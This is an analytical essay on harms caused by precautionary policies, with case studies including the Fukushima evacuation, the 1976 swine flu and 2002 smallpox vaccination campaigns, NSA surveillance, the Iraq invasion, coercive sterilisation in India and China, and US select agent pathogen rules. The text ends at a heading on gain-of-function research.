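The verdict concerns people who stayed away for years, so it does not show that leaving for a few weeks was wrong. Risks also vary widely around the average. A child could develop a radiation-induced cancer decades later, while a bedridden woman of 86 will almost certainly die of something else first, and the journey is far more dangerous for her.

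Comparing deaths gives a similar result. The United Nations' radiation committee, UNSCEAR, estimated that evacuation spared adults in the 20-kilometre zone up to about 50 millisieverts (5 rem). Under the linear no-threshold model, that dose adds a quarter of a percentage point to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If all of the zone's roughly 78,000 people had avoided the full dose, the evacuation would have prevented about 195 deaths. Most people avoided less, so the model implies fewer deaths prevented. Deaths in the zone's care institutions alone rose by 208 in a year. The evacuation looks better when measured in life-years, because a fatal cancer might shorten a life by 15 or 20 years, while many of the care-home residents had only a year or two left. It may well have been right to evacuate young families but not bedridden people.

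When officials gave the order, they did not know these doses or how much more radioactive material would escape. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people as far away as Tokyo might have to leave. The wind blew most of the fallout over the Pacific instead. It is therefore unfair to judge the first order by the doses people actually avoided.

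This reply is convincing for the first days but weaker for relocations that continued for years after scientists had measured the contamination. It also does not justify the lack of plans, because uncertainty about the size of a release is a reason to have stretchers, vehicles and receiving hospitals ready. In simulations by Matsumoto and colleagues, sheltering indoors for two days cut a person's dose over the following week by about 60% in a large release. But they stress that staying put is often impossible after an earthquake. In 2011, hospitals that the government had told to shelter ran out of staff and supplies and had to evacuate in a hurry.

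### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found that he had caught a pig virus, which experts thought was related to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Blood tests suggested it had infected about 230 soldiers. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Clinics opened on 1 October and vaccinated about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, before the government suspended the programme on 16 December. The virus caused no outbreak outside the base.

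Officials stopped the vaccinations because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. It causes weakness or paralysis, sometimes in the muscles needed for breathing. Most patients recover, but some are left disabled and a few die. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these, 532 had recently received the vaccine.

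The vaccine did not cause all 532 cases. The syndrome strikes one or two people in 100,000 every year, so a group of 45 million would have about 50 to 100 cases in any six weeks. To allow for this, the investigators used the rate among unvaccinated people in the same months:

Excess cases = cases among the vaccinated − (weekly rate among the unvaccinated × number vaccinated × weeks of follow-up)

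There was just under one excess case per 100,000 vaccinations, or around 400 in total. Most of the excess fell within five weeks of the injection, which also points to the vaccine. Critics suspected that doctors who had heard about the link diagnosed the syndrome more readily in vaccinated patients. Researchers later reviewed the records in Michigan and Minnesota using stricter criteria and still found about seven times the normal risk in the first six weeks.

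Earlier, in October, several states suspended vaccination without such a calculation because three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died soon after receiving injections at the same clinic. When clinics vaccinate millions of old people, some will die the next day by coincidence, and investigators found no link between the injections and the Pittsburgh deaths.

About 30 of the vaccinated Guillain-Barré patients died, so there were probably about 25 excess deaths. If vaccinating 45 million people would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, the programme would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 400. The figure of 10,000 is modest, given that the 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. In the spring of 1976 experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, according to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair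 for the government in 1978.

Those numbers made it reasonable to produce the vaccine. Using it in October is harder to defend, because the virus had not reappeared for eight months. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in March both to produce the vaccine and to give it to everyone, without settling what evidence would change their minds. Storing the vaccine would have let officials vaccinate people later without injuring anyone in the meantime. Officials replied that influenza can spread across the country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. That risk was real, but it fell as the months passed.

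### Smallpox, 2002 to 2003

By 1980, smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, American officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group had kept some of the virus. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced mandatory vaccination for about 500,000 troops and voluntary vaccination for about as many health workers. Up to 10 million other emergency workers were to follow.

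The vaccine contained a live virus and was known to be unusually dangerous. Using surveys from the 1960s, health officials forecast one or two deaths and 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions, such as brain inflammation or a spreading skin infection, per million first-time recipients. Clinics turned away people with eczema or weak immune systems, who were most at risk.

By the end of 2003 the programme had vaccinated only about 38,000 civilians. Christine Casey and colleagues at the CDC counted 100 serious adverse events among them, including three deaths. The forecast implied fewer than one death per ten programmes of that size. The screening seems to have worked well, because no one needed the standard treatment for the feared skin infections. Unexpectedly, 21 people, about 1 in 1,800, developed inflammation of the heart muscle or the membrane around it. Two of the three deaths followed heart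 attacks, but nobody established that the vaccine caused the heart attacks, and some middle-aged volunteers would have had one anyway.

Military records settled the question for heart inflammation. Doctors found 18 cases within 30 days among about 231,000 troops vaccinated for the first time, where the usual rate would have produced five. The old surveys had missed the problem partly because most first-time recipients in the 1960s were small children. Finnish doctors had reported it in vaccinated army recruits, but those recruits had received a different strain of the vaccine virus.

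Even the military count was probably too low, because it included only soldiers who felt ill enough to see a doctor. In later trials of a successor vaccine, researchers routinely checked healthy adults' hearts and found suspected inflammation in about 1 in 175 first-time recipients, though many of those cases were mild.

The civilian programme had stalled before most of this was known. Many hospitals declined to take part, and Congress did not provide compensation for injured volunteers until April 2003. News of the heart cases broke in March, and the invasion of Iraq, which began that month, turned up no smallpox. Above all, officials asked health workers to accept a known risk without telling them how likely an attack was. Samuel Bozzette and colleagues had estimated that vaccinating health workers would save lives on balance if the chance of an attack inside a building was above about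 1 in 5, or the chance of a large attack at an airport was above about 1 in 500. Without an official estimate to compare with those thresholds, health workers had little reason to volunteer.

### The people who do not appear in the records

Doctors in these cases could often identify who had been harmed and how, which researchers studying air pollution could not. But medical records don't identify the people a precaution protects. In the vaccination programmes there were no such people to identify, because neither disease arrived, and the value of the protection can only be estimated by a calculation like Bozzette's.

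The records don't show lost trust either. More than 4,000 people filed claims for injuries from the 1976 vaccine, and the head of the CDC lost his job. Public health officials have often said that the affair made Americans warier of flu vaccines for decades. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody records who stays away from clinics, and distrust of government was growing in the 1970s for many other reasons.

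Another, more measurable benefit of the affair was that American health agencies watched for Guillain-Barré syndrome from the start of the vaccination campaign in 2009, when a different swine flu caused a pandemic. They found one to two excess cases per million people vaccinated, well under a quarter of the 1976 rate, and the campaign continued.

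## Official inquiries: surveillance, the Iraq invasion and forced sterilisation

Outside researchers could not study whether the American government's collection of telephone records did any good while it was secret. An official inquiry can examine such a measure afterwards, because it can read classified files, question officials and compare what ministers said in public with what their advisers had told them. But it rarely has a comparison group like the airports that had not yet begun to screen bags. The government collected everyone's phone records at once, which left no unaffected group to compare, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Iraq if America had not invaded.

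### Collecting the nation's call records

Soon after the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of it in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

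Medine (2014) explained the system to Congress in *Statement of David Medine*. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. Certain phone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record listed the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

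To search the database, an analyst needed a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second) and every number in contact with the second group (the third). For example, if a suspect called a friend and the friend called a dentist, any patient who called that dentist would be three hops from the suspect.

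If each number had 75 new contacts, one seed would lead to 75 numbers at the first hop, 5,625 at the second and about 422,000 at the third. Real contacts overlap, so the true figures would be lower. From 2012 the NSA's computers ran these searches automatically for every approved seed and saved the results in a second database, the "corporate store", which analysts could search without showing any further grounds for suspicion.

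### No case that made a difference

The Board reported in January 2014, after classified briefings and a review of case documents. It identified no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had clearly changed the outcome, and it knew of no previously undiscovered plot that they had directly helped to expose. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver later convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without the records.

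Officials had suggested that the phone records were much more useful. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, but most of those cases involved a different programme. According to Medine, the phone records had mainly given investigators extra leads on people they already knew about, or shown that a foreign plot had no American participants. The extra leads largely duplicated what the FBI was collecting for itself.

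The Board voted three to two to end the programme. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, explained their votes at a Senate hearing in February 2014, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015). Brand thought the intrusion was small because the database contained only numbers, without names, and the rules on searching it were strict. She also thought the programme should not be judged by the plots it had foiled, because it might help with the next big threat even if it had not helped with a recent one. In her view, it could also rule out a threat, which might spare the government from grounding every aircraft in the country.

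Brand has a point about rare events. If a programme proves decisive once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing no such case in seven years is about 70%. If it proves decisive once a year on average, that chance is less than 1 in 1,000. The Board's finding is therefore strong evidence that the records were not often decisive, but it is little help in judging whether they might have been decisive once in a generation.

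This defence would justify almost any surveillance measure, however useless. The majority also replied, convincingly, that investigators with a suspicious number could get its records from the phone company under other laws. Bulk collection therefore had to be compared with a slower, narrower search and judged by the time it saved and the older records it preserved. Medine quoted the 9/11 Commission's view that the government should have to show that a power makes the country safer.

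The Board's members also disagreed about the law. Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The majority argued that the records of a whole nation could not all be relevant, and that the law gave the NSA no right to collect anything. In a dissent quoted by the legal website Just Security, Brand called the question difficult but the government's interpretation reasonable. Fifteen judges of the surveillance court had renewed the programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the Board's majority that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

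### A narrower programme that also failed

Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. The replacement began that November, according to a follow-up by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Under the new system, companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to obtain those within two hops of a suspicious number.

In 2017 the NSA still received about 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders on only 40 targets. Phone companies also sent it records it had no right to receive. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting everything it had collected since 2015, because it could not separate the lawful records from the others. It found more errors later that year and suspended the programme in early 2019. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

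The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the replacement in February 2020. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from the new records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, agents looked into a person and took no further action. After the other, they opened an investigation, but the Board did not disclose the outcome. According to a separate statement in the Board's report, the replacement cost over $100 million in three years, and errors recurred even after the NSA had worked hard to fix them.

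At the usual American figure of about $10 million per death prevented, the programme had to save about ten lives to justify its budget, even ignoring the lost privacy. One investigation might conceivably have saved that many, but nothing the Board published suggests that it did.

Reacting too strongly to such failures may also cause harm. A footnote to another statement from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who describes a recurring cycle in which security agencies act at the edge of the law, suffer for it and become timid, until the next crisis pushes them back to the edge. If he is right, a scandal over one precaution may leave the agencies less able to prevent an attack and make the next precaution worse.

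### Why the Board preferred Section 702

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged another NSA programme much more favourably. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government read the emails and listen to the calls of foreigners abroad, and compel American companies to help. This intrudes far more on the person affected than a list of numbers does. But the Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) stresses that analysts choose each target individually, because they expect that person to communicate foreign intelligence. There were 89,138 targets in 2013.

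The Board found about 30 cases in which information collected under Section 702 first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, and about 20 in which it supported an existing investigation. By a rough count, these cases led to well over 100 arrests. Around 40 of the cases concerned only foreign countries, so Americans were not the main people the surveillance protected.

In the best-known case, in September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it, urgently asking how to mix ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and was planning with others to bomb the New York subway within days. He pleaded guilty. The Board thought that the attack might have succeeded if the NSA had not intercepted the emails.

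That claim depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the Board asked whether the government could have monitored the courier under the older procedure, which requires a court to find probable cause that each target is an agent of a foreign power. Sometimes it could have, but applications often took weeks, and the effort limited how many people the government could watch. The Zazi case can at least be traced easily from one intercepted email to one bomber, and the bulk records produced no comparable case.

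Under Section 702, the government also obtains messages from Americans who communicate with foreign targets, and nobody knows how many messages. In 2014 the Board saw no evidence of deliberate abuse. But a court opinion released in 2023 reported about 278,000 improper FBI searches of surveillance data, including one for the names of 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Board reviewed the programme again in 2023, and its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, told The Record that all five members considered the programme valuable and in need of significant reform.

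### Did surveillance stop people reading?

Medine predicted that bulk collection would have a chilling effect. If the government keeps a record of every call, a whistleblower may decide not to ring a journalist, and a member of a controversial group may stop ringing its office. Such decisions would leave little trace. But web traffic can be measured, so researchers could compare it before and after the disclosures of June 2013, when millions of people suddenly learned that the government might be watching.

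Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in several countries before and after that date. They had volunteers rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports a resulting 5% fall in searches for sensitive terms. Google published only a sample, scaled from 0 to 100 to show a term's share of all searches, so the researchers could not tell how many searches people had given up.

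Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia instead, where actual page views are public. He took 48 articles matching terms that the Department of Homeland Security links to terrorism when it monitors social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

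A fall in the average might only continue an earlier decline, so Penney also fitted a line to each period:

Monthly views = a + b × month + c × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × months since June 2013

Here a is the starting level, b is the original trend, c is the sudden jump or drop at the time of the disclosures, and d is any later change in the trend. The estimate of c was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the 2.96 million views in May 2013. In this version of the analysis, d was not statistically significant, so views did not soon recover from the June drop.

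This result has two weaknesses. Penney had no true control group, because the disclosures reached everyone at once, but he compared the articles with other security topics and with Wikipedia's most popular pages. The Signpost points out that he counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift was gradual, so it can explain part of the lower average much more easily than a sudden drop.

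The choice of articles is a bigger problem. The government's list includes Hamas and countries such as Iraq and Pakistan, and traffic to articles about them depends heavily on the news. Israel and Hamas were at war in Penney's two most extreme months, November 2012 and July 2014. In April 2013 two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, which probably sent readers to articles about terrorism. A spike shortly before June would tilt the first line upwards and make the drop look larger than it was. The news about the NSA may also have displaced other stories that usually led people to these articles.

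Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint of 3, though Penney interprets it as a sign that people would avoid the topics. A minority may still have felt strongly enough to change what they read, and that could be enough to produce a fall of a fifth.

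Other studies found smaller effects. Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, and found an immediate reaction that soon faded. His data ended in January 2014, while Penney's ran for another seven months. In an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, the risk of embarrassing exposure online had little effect on participants' behaviour, but the participants may not have been typical.

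Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoided lawful reading for a time, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. Newspapers revealed the phone records programme and PRISM, the part of Section 702 that obtains messages from internet companies, within days of each other. PRISM has more to do with what people read online, so some of the chilling effect may be a harm caused by the programme that the Board found useful. The effect also came from the disclosure, because people do not change what they read in response to a programme they have never heard of, though they cannot object to it either.

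### A wrong entry on a watch list

Some surveillance harms fall on one identifiable person. In 2001 the Canadian police became interested in Maher Arar, an engineer in Ottawa, after he met a man they were investigating. They asked American officials to put Arar and his wife on a border watch list and, with no basis, described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda.

American officials detained Arar in September 2002 as he changed planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where he was born. Syrian officers tortured him and held him for about a year, mostly in a cell the size of a grave. In 2006, a Canadian commission of inquiry under the judge Dennis O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada. It concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on the false information in deciding to send him to Syria. Canada apologised and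 paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars.

O'Connor could trace the error because he had the police files. The United States refused to take part, so he could not establish exactly what its officials were thinking. American courts dismissed Arar's lawsuit without deciding whether his account was true. Arar's case proves that wrongful listing can do terrible harm, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

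### Iraq: weapons that did not exist

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq. They publicly justified the invasion mainly as a precaution. They said that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones, and that he might use them or give them to terrorists. They said they feared an attack far deadlier than that of September 2001.

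After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of weapons experts, searched the country. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stocks around the same time, although Saddam hoped to resume such work once sanctions ended. That year the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the main judgements in the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 were overstated or unsupported. In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb said American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost everything to do with Iraq's weapons. Much of the case for biological weapons had come from one defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story.

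The commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by the former civil servant John Chilcot, examined this and reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify, and had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were asking for more time, and letting them continue would have been a much less dangerous precaution than invading.

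Chilcot called the planning for the period after the invasion "wholly inadequate". He rejected the argument that the problems were clear only in hindsight, because officials had been explicitly warned of internal conflict, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq. British intelligence had also warned that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. The risk created by the invasion was therefore partly of the same kind as the risk it was meant to reduce. The jihadist group that grew out of the fighting later became Islamic State.

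Nobody knows how many people died. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of civilian deaths, had recorded about 48,000 violent deaths by June 2006. A household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 for the same period, and one by Gilbert Burnham and colleagues in *The Lancet* estimated 601,000. In 2013 Amy Hagopian and colleagues published a survey covering the years to 2011.

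| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | March 2003 to June 2006 | Reported violent deaths of civilians | About 48,000 |
| Iraqi government and World Health Organization | March 2003 to June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 |
| Burnham and colleagues | March 2003 to July 2006 | Violent deaths | 601,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | March 2003 to mid-2011 | Excess deaths from all causes | 405,000 |

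The first count is too low, because reporters miss many deaths in a war. The *Lancet* figure is probably much too high. The government's survey visited about five times as many households, and a professional association of pollsters censured Burnham for refusing to disclose details of his methods. The margin of error around Hagopian's estimate runs from 48,000 to 751,000. She compares wartime deaths with the death rate just before the war, which assumes that without an invasion Iraq would have stayed as it was in 2002, under Saddam and international sanctions.

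If the invasion of Iraq caused 150,000 deaths, and an Iraqi nuclear weapon would have killed 500,000 people in a foreign city, the invasion had to lower the chance of such an attack by more than 30 percentage points to save lives on balance. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to treat even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Removing a 1% chance of that attack would save 5,000 lives on average.

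### Was the war a precaution at all?

Scholars disagree about how far fear of catastrophe motivated the invasion. Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials involved, argues in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) that Bush sincerely feared another attack, but that confidence in American power made him reckless. The political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that the administration wanted to restore America's standing by publicly crushing an enemy, and that Iraq was a convenient choice. Others point to oil, the hope of spreading democracy, or the American policy, official since 1998, of seeking Saddam's removal.

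Paul Wolfowitz, then the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for the invasion because everyone could agree on it. He also named terrorism and Saddam's treatment of Iraqis as serious concerns, although critics often quote the remark as a confession that the fear was invented. Inquiries are good at recovering such statements and memos, but they have more difficulty establishing which of several sincere motives was decisive, and the people involved may not know either.

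Fear was probably a real motive for invading Iraq, though not the only one. If it was only a pretext, the deaths there are not strictly harm caused by a precaution. Either way, it would have been hard to win the support of Congress and the British Parliament without that fear.

### Forced sterilisation in India

Indian officials had worried about population growth since the 1950s. Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 brought parts of the country close to famine, and President Lyndon Johnson held back American grain shipments to push India towards farming reform and birth control. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Similar fears led foreign donors and lenders to finance India's family-planning programme.

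In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency. The government jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no public office, made sterilisation one of his main campaigns. The national population policy of April 1976 argued that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate.

After voters removed Gandhi in 1977, the new government appointed a commission under a former chief justice, J. C. Shah. It found that clinics had sterilised 2.6 million people in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, almost twice that year's target. States had given sterilisation quotas to teachers, police officers and clerks, and withheld the pay of those who brought in too few people. Officials refused licences, loans and irrigation water to men who had not been sterilised. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana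 before dawn and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilised many of them. The commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

These deaths amount to about 1 for every 6,000 operations. The death count is uncertain, because local officials had reasons to hide deaths and some patients would have died anyway. The number of people coerced is harder to estimate. Clinics performed about 1.35 million sterilisations in 1974–75, before the emergency. At that rate they would have performed 2.7 million over the next two years, instead of 10.7 million. Pressure or payment may therefore account for about 8 million, though some of those people surely wanted the operation or the money. Counting only the deaths would miss most of the harm, since each person sterilised by force lost the ability to have children.

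The campaign did not clearly prevent anything. India's harvests grew because of better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, which the sterilisations did not affect. Many of the sterilised men already had several children and might not have had more. Anger at the campaign also damaged voluntary family planning. Sterilisations fell below 1 million in 1977–78, and later programmes concentrated on women, for whom the operation is riskier. Indian women now have about two children on average, down from about five in the mid-1970s, and most of that fall came after the emergency ended.

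The forecasts gave officials a reason to regard coercion as a duty. When Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976, he praised the government's determination to control population growth. But the forecasts were not the only cause. Sanjay Gandhi was also displaying his power, and the emergency had removed the restraint that courts and newspapers might have provided.

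### China's missile scientists

Forecasts influenced China's one-child policy more directly, as the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh showed in *Just One Child* (2008). Song Jian, an expert on missile guidance, had met European researchers who were applying control theory to population. He and his colleagues calculated that China would have over 4 billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children each, and that its ideal population was about 700 million. Few Chinese demographers had computers or much political standing after the Cultural Revolution, and the precise numbers impressed the leadership. In 1980 the Communist Party asked couples to have only one child.

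Song's arithmetic was sound, but his projection relied on the weak assumption that women would continue to have three children. The average had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade, through campaigns for later marriage and longer gaps between births. Those campaigns also put pressure on people, but less than the one-child policy did.

Enforcement of China's birth limits was harshest in 1983, when the health ministry recorded 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. An unknown share were forced. The government later said its policies had prevented 400 million births. Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu argued in 2013 that this figure does not account for how much births would have fallen anyway, as they did in Thailand and South Korea.

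In 1985, the economist Liang Zhongtang, who had opposed China's one-child policy from the start, persuaded the authorities to let couples in Yicheng county have two children, spaced several years apart. The county's population then grew more slowly than the national average. One rural county proves little about the whole country, but the result undermines the claim that only a one-child limit could have worked. China ended the policy at the start of 2016 and has never held a public inquiry into it, so the evidence on how officials enforced it comes from scholars, health statistics and the families affected.

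### Checks that came too late

In several of these cases, officials kept the evidence secret, the people affected had little chance to challenge it, and nobody independent tested it until after the harm was done. When the surveillance court first approved the collection of phone records in 2006, it heard only from government lawyers and gave no written reasons. The law required the government to send Congress the court's important opinions, but there was none to send. The court first explained its reasoning in August 2013, nearly three months after the leak.

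Judges miss things even when they hear both sides. Patricia Wald, a Board member and former appeals judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that seven of the 33 opinions she wrote in one year had sent the case back because the lower court had not dealt with an important legal point, although both sides had lawyers. Someone in Arar's position had no lawyer present when officials added his name to a list, and did not know the list existed.

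Before the Iraq war, the classified estimate of October 2002 recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version left out that dissent and many of the caveats. In India, the Supreme Court ruled in April 1976 that prisoners could not challenge their detention during the emergency, which left people who resisted sterilisation with little protection from arrest.

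Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a terrorist who knows which email address the NSA is watching will stop using it. A secret measure can also be useful. The Section 702 programme also began in secret, and no judge reviews its individual targets, but the Board credited it with helping to stop attacks. Because inquiries mostly follow failures, nobody knows how much more often secret measures fail than open ones.

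## Research records: pathogen controls and secrecy

Rules on dangerous pathogens leave better public records than secret surveillance does, because scientists publish papers, apply for grants and register their laboratories. But no study of these controls has measured deaths. The evidence concerns the amount and cost of research, so any estimate of deaths has to rely partly on assumptions.

### The select agent rules

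In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail, using forged letterhead for a laboratory that was actually his home. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that the supplier became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about the delay. Police found the three vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from owning the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of select agents, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any agent on the list.

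A laboratory that merely kept a select agent did not have to register. This gap became obvious in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The FBI asked health officials which laboratories held anthrax, but the list they could supply was probably incomplete.

The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred certain people from having select agents, including convicted criminals, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required anyone who possessed a select agent to register, accept inspections and keep it secure. Everyone with access had to pass a government background check. At first the same controls applied to every agent on the list, regardless of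 how useful it might be to a terrorist. After an order by President Obama in 2010, officials picked out 13 agents for extra security.

### Papers per million dollars

Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of the two laws in 2010. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola, which are both select agents, and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not. They divided each count by the research funding for that organism. Morse reports their results, which can be used to calculate the cost per paper.

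| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The yearly number of papers on the two select agents rose markedly after 2002, and more institutions took part. The laws did not deter newcomers either. Even allowing for the extra money, more new authors entered the field than before, and there was no such increase for *Klebsiella*. Many of the new authors soon left, though Morse suggests that these may have been students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

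The effect on foreign partnerships is less clear. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that American laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola collaborated less with foreign ones, but according to Morse, the counts show a decline only for anthrax.

### Was it the rules or the money?

A sudden rise in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar even if no new rules are introduced. The best-prepared laboratories are usually funded already, so new money goes to beginners, buildings and equipment. A grant may also take years to produce a paper. If a field that publishes 170 papers on $10 million receives ten times the funding and only triples its output, it will publish about 5 papers per million dollars instead of 17.

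Something like this probably happened with anthrax. If papers per dollar fell from 17 to 3 while the number of papers rose, funding must have grown at least nearly sixfold. Much of the new money was for vaccines and drugs, which require expensive animal experiments and may lead to a product but few papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* corrects only for changes that affected microbiology in general, such as universities charging more of their salaries to grants. It doesn't correct for the surge in biodefence funding, because *Klebsiella* research didn't receive it. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a 3.7-fold rise in cost per paper for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola, and the surge in funding could explain much of that.

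The difference between anthrax and Ebola is also hard to explain by the laws alone, since the same laws covered both. Ebola laboratories may already have had heavy security, so the new rules added less, or anthrax may have had the bigger surge. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Comparing the number of anthrax papers per euro of research funding in France and Germany might come closer to isolating the effect of the rules. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001, while France passed very strict ones, and *Bacillus anthracis* research continued there without a surge in funding as large as the American one. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* lists France, Canada and Singapore as the three most stringent countries.

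Scientists' accounts leave little doubt that the rules slowed research and diverted money from it. Some told the Carnegie Mellon team that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, walls and cameras. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 she got clearance to enter a top-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter a laboratory one level lower and start training for the top level. She had also spent nine months trying to obtain from Germany a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier. The Army has additional rules, so the two laws did not cause all of these delays. A doubling of costs in some laboratories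 is believable, but the fivefold rise is not good evidence of what the laws did.

A count of papers leaves out some of the harms. In October 2001 Iowa State University, with the FBI's agreement, destroyed an anthrax collection that went back decades because the university did not want to guard it. In 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing and was soon arrested. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges about plague but convicted him of shipping samples to Tanzania without a permit and of financial offences. He went to prison for two years. Morse cites a later survey in which many select agent researchers worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers, though 93% of respondents thought the government should regulate these agents.

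The benefit is harder to establish than the cost. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody recorded thefts before the rules, so there is nothing to compare this with. Anyone with some training can also isolate anthrax from infected animals, though it matters which strain they get. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and made nobody ill, at least partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. Morse, who helped to design the 1996 rules, admits that their effect on terrorists is difficult to determine.

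### Two pauses on gain-of-function research

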